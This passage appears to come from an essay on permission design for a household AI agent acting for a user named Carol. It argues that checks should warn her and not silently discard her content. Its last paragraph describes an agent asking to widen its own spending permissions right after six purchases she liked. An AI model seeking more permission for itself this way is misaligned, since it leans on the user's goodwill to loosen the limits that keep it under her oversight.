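Carol's judgment matters most for Monday's note. An automated check can warn her about a suspicious sender, but it shouldn't discard the note without telling her just because it's about health. On Tuesday, she should decide about the payment without having to vouch for the code. If the scanner or the trial run finds a problem, the software should block the script rather than ask her to overrule a warning she can't assess.

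Friday's request shouldn't come from the agent. Auto mode is already designed to block an agent's attempts to change its own permissions, and a household agent should have the same restriction. Carol could still open the payment settings and allow $100 a month if the constant questions annoy her. She would choose the amount and the time herself, instead of answering an agent that has just made six purchases she liked.
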